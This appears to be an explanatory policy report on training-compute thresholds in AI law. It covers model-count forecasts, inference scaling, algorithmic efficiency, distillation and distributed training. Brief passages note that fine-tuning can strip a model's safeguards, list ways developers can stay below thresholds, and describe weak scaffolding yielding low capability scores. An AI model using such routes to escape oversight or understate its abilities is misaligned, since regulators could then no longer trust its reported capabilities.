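| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force; duties began in August 2025 | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Report to the federal government |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 | Publish a transparency report, report safety incidents |
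| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect in January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours, among other duties |

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Act then treats the model as posing systemic risk. *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this standard is relative, the Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for instance when algorithms or hardware have improved.

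A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model meets the threshold, and it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting it. The Commission's *Article 52* also requires a public list of systemic-risk models. The Commission can add a model that is below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces these criteria.

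The duties include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that its AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2026. EU legislators had delayed other parts of the Act the month before, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that they left these duties unchanged.

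In the United States the usual threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced it in October 2023. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Running at full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the figure.

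California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, although National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that some provisions take effect on other dates. Its training-compute threshold determines which developers must publish a transparency report. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish an annual framework for managing their models' risks, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53's deadline depends on the incident's severity.

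### What counts towards the total

A threshold needs a rule about which stages of training count. The EU recital counts initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples written by another model). According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and SB 53 applies, although neither stage alone would have crossed the threshold.

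Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). For a model that only just passes the EU line, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Much smaller changes can matter for safety, since fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals. The rule gives companies certainty, but it defines a significant change by the compute used rather than the effect on the model.

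The guidelines also give an indicative figure for when a model counts as general-purpose at all. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the draft proposed 10²² FLOP and the final version raised this to 10²³. A tenfold change within a few months suggests there was little evidence for any particular number. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines are not binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

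All these laws depend on developers to report their own compute. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures. Outsiders can only make rough estimates. Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but it classed only nine of those estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that level.

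When a developer had published too little about a model, Epoch often estimated its training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known training compute, these estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5. An authority could use such an estimate to decide which developers to question, but not to prove that a model at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP had crossed the EU threshold.

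### A fixed line and a growing frontier

If the compute of the largest training run grows 5x a year, it increases tenfold in log 10 / log 5, or 1.43 years. The same increase takes 1.66 years at 4x a year and 1.29 years at 6x. A fixed threshold initially equal to the largest run's compute would therefore be only one tenth of the largest run's compute in less than two years, even at the slow end of Epoch's range.

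EU legislators agreed on their threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, when the largest known model, Google's Gemini Ultra, had already been trained with about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the threshold. The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was at first higher than the training compute of any known model. Epoch AI had projected that the largest models would pass 10²⁶ in 2024 if compute grew 4x a year. The first in its data to do so was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, a few months later than projected.

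The next table extends the frontier at 5x a year from Grok 4, the record-holder of July 2025:

| | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of 10²⁵ | Multiple of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 | 5 |
| Mid-2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 250 | 25 |
| Mid-2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1,250 | 125 |
| Mid-2028 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 6,250 | 625 |

On this projection, a new model that barely crosses the EU threshold in mid-2027 will have used less than a thousandth of the largest model's training compute. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires a model to match the most advanced models, which this one could hardly do. But it may be more capable than GPT-4, which crossed the threshold in 2022, because algorithms have improved since then. Whether the law should still cover it depends on whether the danger comes from being near the frontier or from reaching a fixed level of ability.

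### Forecasts of the number of models

A regulator also needs to know how many models a threshold will cover. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated this in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, using 296 models from Epoch's database of notable models. They first projected the world's total AI compute. The historical growth rate was 6.3x a year, while an analysis of chip supply and data-centre construction gave 3.4x. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, for an average of 4.1x a year.

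They then assumed that developers would spend 40 percent of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. They gave the largest model between 5 and 50 percent of each year's training compute and assumed that the rest would follow the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 percent. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

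The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets:

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

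The total number of models above a fixed threshold rises faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. Suppose models are sorted into bands by training compute, each band ten times higher than the one below. In past data, each band's total compute is about ten times that of the band below, but each of its models also uses about ten times as much. Every band therefore gains roughly the same number of models, about 15 a year based on Kumar and Manning's results. Growth of 4.1x a year moves the frontier up by 0.61 of a band, so about nine more new models cross the threshold each year than the year before. Their median projections for the 10²⁵ threshold are close to this pattern, with 22, 32, 40 and 48 new models in successive years.

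Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead began by projecting the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, hardware performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed relative to the largest run as it was between 2010 and 2024, while allowing the number of models near the frontier to change. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6x a year and its cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. The number of notable models released each year grows by 18 percent.

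This gives about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The first two figures are close to Kumar and Manning's, but the third is near the top of their range. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Epoch also modelled a conservative scenario, in which spending stops growing at $30 billion per cluster, and an aggressive one, in which it reaches $1 trillion. These scenarios give 61 and 528 models by 2030. Epoch found that the world could not supply enough electricity for all the training runs in its first version of the median scenario, so it cut the cost of the largest cluster from $300 billion to $200 billion. Even then, training would need about half of the 100 gigawatts that Epoch expected AI to use worldwide.

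To test its method, Epoch used data up to 2022 to predict how many models would appear in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models across four thresholds, or by 8.5 when Epoch used data only up to 2019. Kumar and Manning report that their 90 percent ranges contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023. That test is less demanding, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years and some of the ranges were wide. For models above 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2023, the range was 36 to 128, and the true number was 54.

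Epoch AI's list of 33 models runs only to the middle of 2025. Kumar and Manning's medians were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 is almost exactly on their projected path. There is less evidence for the 10²⁶ threshold. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above it, and Epoch calls the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Grok 4, which came too late for the list, brings the total to three, which would be the bottom of the projected range for the whole of 2025. Eight other models have no numerical estimate, and several of them may well have exceeded 10²⁶.

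Kumar and Manning's 90 percent range includes no model above 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. If training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4's level, it will pass 10²⁸ FLOP in May 2027. If it grows 4x a year, it will pass that threshold in September. At either rate, this part of the forecast would be too low.

The number of models that a law covers will differ from these counts. Three of the 33 are video generators, which may not be general-purpose models under the EU Act, and several come from Chinese developers that may not offer them in Europe. Kumar and Manning also note that a law might discourage companies from releasing models. Modified versions, which neither forecast counts, could raise the number. Both forecasts also leave out many models well below the frontier because those are less likely to be notable. At least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, but Epoch's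 database of notable models included only 156 of them.

### Fixed, rising and frontier-relative thresholds

A regulator facing 165 models instead of 23 can hire more staff, reduce the duties for less risky models, or change the threshold. The laws differ in how easily officials can change it. The EU Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's threshold every year, according to Orrick. A California Assembly committee noted that SB 1047, an earlier state bill that the governor vetoed, would have left changes to one of its thresholds to the legislature.

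Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate, 23 fall between the current and proposed thresholds, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect would be temporary, since training compute growing at 5x a year would offset the tenfold increase in about 17 months.

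A threshold that rises on a fixed schedule would avoid repeated decisions, but legislators would have to forecast how fast training compute will grow. Suppose a threshold started at 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and rose 5x a year. If training compute grew only 2.5x a year from Grok 4, in step with current growth in the supply of chips, the threshold would overtake the largest model after 2.3 years, and the law would cover no new models.

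Kumar and Manning studied a threshold that rises with the training compute of the largest model. Every three months, for example, a regulator could identify the largest model so far and apply the rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. They estimate that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The 90 percent ranges for these estimates start at 6 or 7 models and end at between 25 and 35. The regulator's workload would stay steady because each size range contains about the same number of models.

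This design needs information that regulators may not have. If the largest run is secret or foreign, they will set the line too low. One unusually large model can also raise the line for everyone. When Grok-3 appeared in February 2025, the line would have risen to a tenth of its training compute, or 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would then have fallen below it. Developers also couldn't be sure of their duties a year ahead, because those would depend on what their competitors had trained.

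A fixed threshold suits risks that begin at some level of ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, as long as reaching that level keeps requiring about the same compute. A threshold that moves with the frontier suits risks from models whose abilities nobody has seen before. A law could use both, requiring light reporting above a low fixed threshold and full evaluations near the frontier.

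### Reasoning models and compute spent after training

Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by having them reason at length before they answer. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 200 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁶. If it makes 100 such attempts and keeps the best, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁸. This is 10,000 times as much compute for a single question, but the training compute is the same.

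Repeated attempts help most when someone can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 percent, that chance is 40 percent for 10 attempts and 92 percent for 50. Repeated attempts are useful to a hacker, who can tell whether a break-in worked. Someone designing a pathogen gains less, because checking each design would take laboratory work. If a model can never do the task, p is zero and extra attempts don't help. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gains are smaller than the formula predicts.

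Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Much of the compute in this training goes into generating the model's attempts at problems. This work resembles inference, but it changes the model and counts under SB 53. The compute that a customer later uses to run the model doesn't count under any of these laws.

A developer can therefore train a smaller model and make up some of the difference by running it for longer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length and sample repeatedly. The second model would use a tenth of the EU threshold. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the real trade-off between training and inference must vary from task to task. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, list four ways to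 stay below a threshold: heavy inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already trained model.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the consequences depend on where the extra inference happens. If users run it after release, training thresholds stop working, but stolen or freely available weights also become less useful because running the model well takes so much compute. If developers run it internally to produce better training data, they could use that data to improve the model and then repeat the process, and outsiders would see little of this. EU law counts compute used to generate synthetic data, so its threshold partly covers this internal use, provided the developer keeps records and reports them honestly.

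### Is training compute a good enough proxy for risk?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. As Kumar and Manning summarise the case, training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and potential risks, and it is easier to measure than the other inputs to AI. The threshold identifies models that deserve closer examination, and any further measures depend on what that examination finds. Developers can also calculate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

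Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that thresholds are short-sighted. According to Ansari, she objects that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Thresholds also don't account for techniques that improve a model after training. If she is right, a legislator who sets a threshold today cannot know which models it will cover in a few years.

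Epoch's method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores is accurate to within a factor of 2.2 on average, which would not be possible if compute and capability had little to do with each other. But Epoch used the method only on models of similar efficiency and excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores reflect extra compute at inference. Training compute is therefore a reasonably good proxy for capability among models built in similar ways at about the same time, and a much worse one across different years and methods.

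Single models can also be misleading at the highest levels of training compute. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch's list gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 probably took less. If so, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, was below the American threshold, though still above the European one unless it took far less compute than GPT-4.5.

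Heim and Koessler's defence is convincing as long as the filter misses few dangerous models, because examining a harmless one takes only some time. A low threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP suits this purpose better, even though it catches many models that need little oversight. Their argument supports a law much less if it imposes expensive duties based on training compute alone. Hooker's objection is stronger against such a law, and it gets stronger each year the threshold stays fixed.

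### Rules for inference

Ansari accepts thresholds as a first screen and asks what could govern a model once people are using it. His September 2026 study covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying what a provider is running, or blocking misuse. For 15 of them, a major provider already sells or operates the underlying technology. He separately rates whether the technology is reliable enough for a regulator.

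The ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have low or medium skill. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs a model itself and wants to deceive inspectors. Anyone able to fine-tune the model can also remove the safeguards inside it, though controls on the platform around it may survive. The study is one researcher's assessment and draws mainly on four companies' products. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating.

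Monitoring inference is also harder than monitoring training. In a training run, one large customer uses thousands of chips for months. Inference involves vast numbers of short requests, many sent by other programs, and a user can spread them over several accounts. Checking individual requests also intrudes on privacy in a way that recording the size of a training run does not. If users run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider can check their requests.

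Large-scale inference still leaves a physical trace because it requires many chips. A group that wanted to run thousands of capable agents for weeks would have to buy or rent them. A regulator could require cloud companies to identify customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, whether for training or inference. That rule would cover large operations, but not someone who asks a capable model one carefully chosen question.

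### Spending, revenue and capability tests

The vetoed SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold, applying only to models whose training compute cost over $100 million. A fixed cost threshold also becomes outdated, but more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that investment in hardware for the largest training run has grown about 3x a year, so it rises tenfold in 2.1 years, compared with 1.4 years for training compute. Cost is also harder to measure than FLOP. A company that owns its chips has to decide how much of their price to assign to one training run, and two developers can pay different amounts for the same computation.

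SB 53 uses revenue as a second test. In 2025, a California Assembly committee proposed a minimum of $100 million a year to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and the final law set it at $500 million. Companies already calculate their revenue, and auditors check it. Revenue also doesn't depend on how a developer divides its compute between training and inference. But a well-funded laboratory could train a very powerful model before it has a product or any revenue, and it would escape SB 53's heavier duties.

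A threshold based on total research and development spending would be harder to avoid. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to Denain and Wu, so a measure of the whole budget would also cover experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Regulators could use it to identify companies that need watching, but not to decide which of their models to examine. The dollar amount would also need updating as the industry grew.

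Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. A law could apply to any model that can, for example, carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. But a model can be tested only after training, and the result depends on the tools and the amount of inference that the testers allow. Scaffolding alone raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by about 30 percentage points, so a developer that tests its model with a weak scaffold could report a reassuringly low score. A regulator would have to specify the tools and the amount of inference as well as the task, and revise them all as methods improve.

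The EU Act already allows this approach, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute. The EU's Joint Research Centre has published six studies on measuring and categorising general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. However, the Commission has to know about a capable model below 10²⁵ FLOP before it can designate it, and only providers whose models meet that threshold must notify the Commission.

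## Capable models on small or scattered hardware

A law that covers only models trained with more than a threshold amount of compute misses any capable model trained with less, and such models become more common as developers learn to do more with the same compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls one model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less training or inference compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the part of that efficiency that comes from better methods and data rather than better chips. The best-known estimates of its growth range from about 3x to about 60x a year. Controls on large clusters could keep a given ability out of most people's reach for several years at the slow end of that range, and for perhaps one or two years at the fast end.

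### How researchers measure efficiency

The simplest approach is to pick an old result and see how little compute can now reproduce it. Hernandez and Brown did this with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019, training a classifier to the same accuracy took 44 times less compute, a halving about every 16 months.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens. They then let each year of progress multiply the effective size of both:

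L = E + A/(N·e^(aY))^α + B/(D·e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which developers get better at using parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b. The fits mostly leave out E because the data were insufficient to estimate it. The compute needed for a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, which is a fall of about 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x. The 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a yearly fall of 1.8x to 6.3x.

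*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives each model a single capability score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models a developer trained the same way, the score rises by k for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Better methods raise the score at any given level of compute by Δb each year, so the compute needed for a fixed score falls each year by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, that factor is about 6.

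The weak point is the value of k, which is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone gives an efficiency gain of 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. A lower k gives a higher estimate, because extra compute then adds less capability and better methods must explain more of the improvement. The full range of estimates is 1x to 50x a year.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. For each of a series of scores on a composite index, the paper finds the models that successively set a new low for the training compute used to reach that score. It then fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate across scores was 16× a year, and an average weighted by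 the author's judgement was 57×, rounded to 60× in the title.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress (how fast others can reproduce an existing ability with less compute) from frontier progress (how far better methods push the most advanced models). Catch-up should be faster because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. The 3x estimate also covers only initial training, so it leaves out the gains from teaching models to reason, and the 6x estimate excludes models trained on a larger model's outputs.

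The rest of the variation is noise. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* reports in its full text that the compute needed to reach one score fell 2.1x a year, while for another it fell almost 30,000x, with each figure based on a handful of models. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the 6x estimate, objected in the comments that such a spread makes the method unreliable. He also suspected that the result depended on two models known for using a lot of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author reran the analysis without them and got 44x and 16x, and Shah withdrew that part of his objection. He agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up progress.

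The exchange also produced a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model from September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Shah predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 12.7x less, and gave an 80 percent interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. The MIRI author expected a reduction of about 20x, with an interval of 2x to 200x. Their central estimates were similar even though they disagreed sharply about the method. The date has passed, but checking the forecast requires a trustworthy compute estimate for the winning model and an index that still measures what it measured in 2025.

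Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and gives a best guess of 10x a year for all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. It also reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill, which implies that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 study estimated. That study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is false.

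| Source | What fell | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for a fixed loss, initial training only | 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute for a fixed capability score, no distilled models | 6x |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10x |
| MIRI | Least compute yet used to reach a fixed index score | 16x to 60x |

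### What a hundredfold fall would mean

Suppose that some ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP of training today, the level of the EU's threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, that is about 2,900 H100 chips running for 100 days. After a hundredfold fall, the same ability takes 10²³ FLOP, or 29 chips for 100 days. The time until then is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement:

| Improvement per year | Years until a hundredfold fall |
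|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 |
| 6x | 2.6 |
| 10x | 2.0 |
| 60x | 1.1 |

The money needed falls faster than the computing power needed, because chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. If efficiency also improves 3x a year, cost falls a hundredfold in 3.1 years, instead of 4.2 years with efficiency gains alone. Cheaper chips make little difference to the timing if efficiency improves 60x a year.

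A regulator can find a project that uses 2,900 chips in a data centre, but a project of 29 chips fits in a few racks and is harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that to detect training to a given level of capability, an authority must either keep extending its monitoring to smaller amounts of compute or include those amounts from the start.

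### Some gains appear only at large scale

All of these rates assume that a better method helps everyone equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining small models with the improvements of the past decade removed. The 2024 study implies a total gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the improvements tested in the 2025 paper accounted for less than 10x, and adding published estimates for the others brought the total to less than 100x.

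They found much of the missing gain in one change, the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and the transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage grew as models improved. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the LSTM and transformer curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives a gain of 3,360x from all the changes together. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from the move to transformers and from the better balance between model size and data that Chinchilla introduced.

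If this is right, a measured rate of progress partly reflects the growth of compute. Developers who scale up get gains that the transformer already made possible, while someone training at 10¹⁶ FLOP sees an improvement of perhaps 20x in a decade, less than the gain from better chips alone. The rate also depends on the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, improves by 63 percent a year against an LSTM baseline as compute grows. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, so the measured rate with that baseline is zero.

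The experiments behind this used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the larger figures are extrapolations over four or more orders of magnitude. Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but far from settled, partly for that reason. Researchers may also have tuned LSTMs less carefully than transformers at large scale.

Better data may help small developers more than better training recipes. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) combined published training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed for a fixed test score by 12.0x, and the newer recipes cut it by 3.7x. The two gains were mostly independent, so a small developer can benefit from downloading a better dataset without having the latest architecture. Together the gains amount to 1.57x a year, well below the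 usual estimates. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since large models have room to learn from mediocre text too.

Which models each study counts can explain the gap between these slow rates and MIRI's fast ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. But the training compute of the smallest model from a major developer to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell by a factor of 50. With small developers included, the factor was close to 8,000. Over the 26 months from January 2023, when a model first passed that score, these factors work out to about 6x and 63x a year, almost exactly the slow and fast rates in dispute.

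The faster figure depends on picking the most compute-efficient model anyone has made. Efficiency varies widely even within a single company. After adjusting for release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a company's models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. A regulator worried about the spread of a dangerous ability should care about the least compute needed to achieve it, which favours the faster estimates. Those estimates should be adjusted down, however, because some of the most efficient models may have learned little beyond the benchmark.

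### Distillation and open weights

One reason small models improve so fast is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the original training compute. Developers now do something similar whenever they train a model on text written by a stronger one.

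Distillation requires a large model, and building one still takes a large cluster that an authority can find. A commenter on MIRI's post argued that rapid catch-up is therefore less alarming than it looks. But this protection lasts only while the large model has not been built or is not accessible. Once a company sells access to it, customers can collect its outputs, and the EU rule that counts compute for synthetic data would include only a small part of the compute used to build the large model.

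A user can run an open-weight model without training one, so a developer's own safeguards can contain an ability only until open models gain it too. The lag can be short. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) described open-weight models like DeepSeek's as not too far behind the leaders in quality.

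A lag in months can be converted into compute. Frontier training compute grows 5x a year, so if efficiency grows between 3x and 10x a year, effective compute grows between 15x and 50x. A six-month lag is then equivalent to having four to seven times less effective compute. This gap is small compared with the hundredfold differences in budget between the largest developers and the rest, which suggests that open-weight developers benefit considerably from distillation, published research or both.

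### What fits on a gaming card

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. A top gaming card has around 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding such a model takes more than 30 cards, which is expensive for a hobbyist but easy for a company to afford.

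In five years, the hardware needed to match GPT-3's performance on the MMLU exam shrank from a rack of data-centre chips to one card in a home computer. GPT-3, the frontier model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and needed about 350 gigabytes at the usual precision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about 20 billion parameters, which occupy roughly 10 gigabytes at four bits each. Epoch AI reports that it does substantially better on MMLU than GPT-3 did, with the same training compute.

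How soon a model that fits on one card will match today's best open models depends on how fast the memory needed for that performance shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the compute needed to run a model at fixed performance, after removing the effect of better hardware, has fallen at close to the 3x-a-year rate for training. The inference estimate rests on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period. If memory requirements fell at the same rate, a model that needs a terabyte today would have an equal that fits in 32 gigabytes after about three years. At 10x a year, it would take 18 months. Models that reason at length would remain harder to run quickly at home, because a single card produces tokens slowly.

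Training on a single card is further off. A card that sustains 10¹⁴ useful operations per second does about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. An ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would have to need 3,200 times less, which would take 7.3 years if the requirement falls 3x a year, 3.5 years at 10x and 2.0 years at 60x. The last figure is doubtful because the fastest rates rely on distillation and a few exceptional models, and because memory would limit the size of the model long before training time did. But Barnett expects compute governance to stop working once a single consumer card can train a dangerous model, and on the middle estimate that is years away rather than decades.

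### Who gains when compute goes further

Greater efficiency widens access, but it also lets the best-funded developers build more capable models, as Sastry and colleagues argued. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown have made the same argument.

To illustrate both effects, suppose the leading developer trains with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and increases this 5x a year, while a small developer never has more than 10²⁴. If efficiency improves 6x a year for both, the small developer can match the leader's present model in about three and a half years. By then the leader is using 266 times as much compute as before, and its advantage in compute has grown from 500x to 133,000x, so the small developer is further behind the leader's newest model.

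Gundlach and colleagues' results would further increase the leader's advantage, since the largest gains would go to whoever trains at the largest scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, the leaders will tend to discover dangerous abilities first, and a government that watches them will get some warning before the abilities spread. The warning would last as long as others take to catch up, which could be three years or less than one.

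### Training across separate sites

Efficiency reduces the number of chips that a project needs. Distributed training could remove the need to keep them in one place.

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to calculate a gradient, a list of suggested changes with one entry for every parameter. All the groups must average their gradients before any can take the next step, to keep the copies identical. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every exchange is 140 gigabytes. A step might take ten seconds to compute, but sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second takes nearly 19 minutes, so the chips would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Data centres avoid this with links hundreds of times faster.

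DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method from Google DeepMind, cuts the number of exchanges. Each site trains its own copy alone for many steps, say 500. The sites then share the net change in each parameter since the last exchange, average those changes, and continue from the common result. In the example above, 500 steps take 83 minutes and the exchange still takes 19, so the chips work about 80 percent of the time. If the sites round each change to four bits instead of 16, the exchange takes under five minutes and the chips work about 95 percent of the time.

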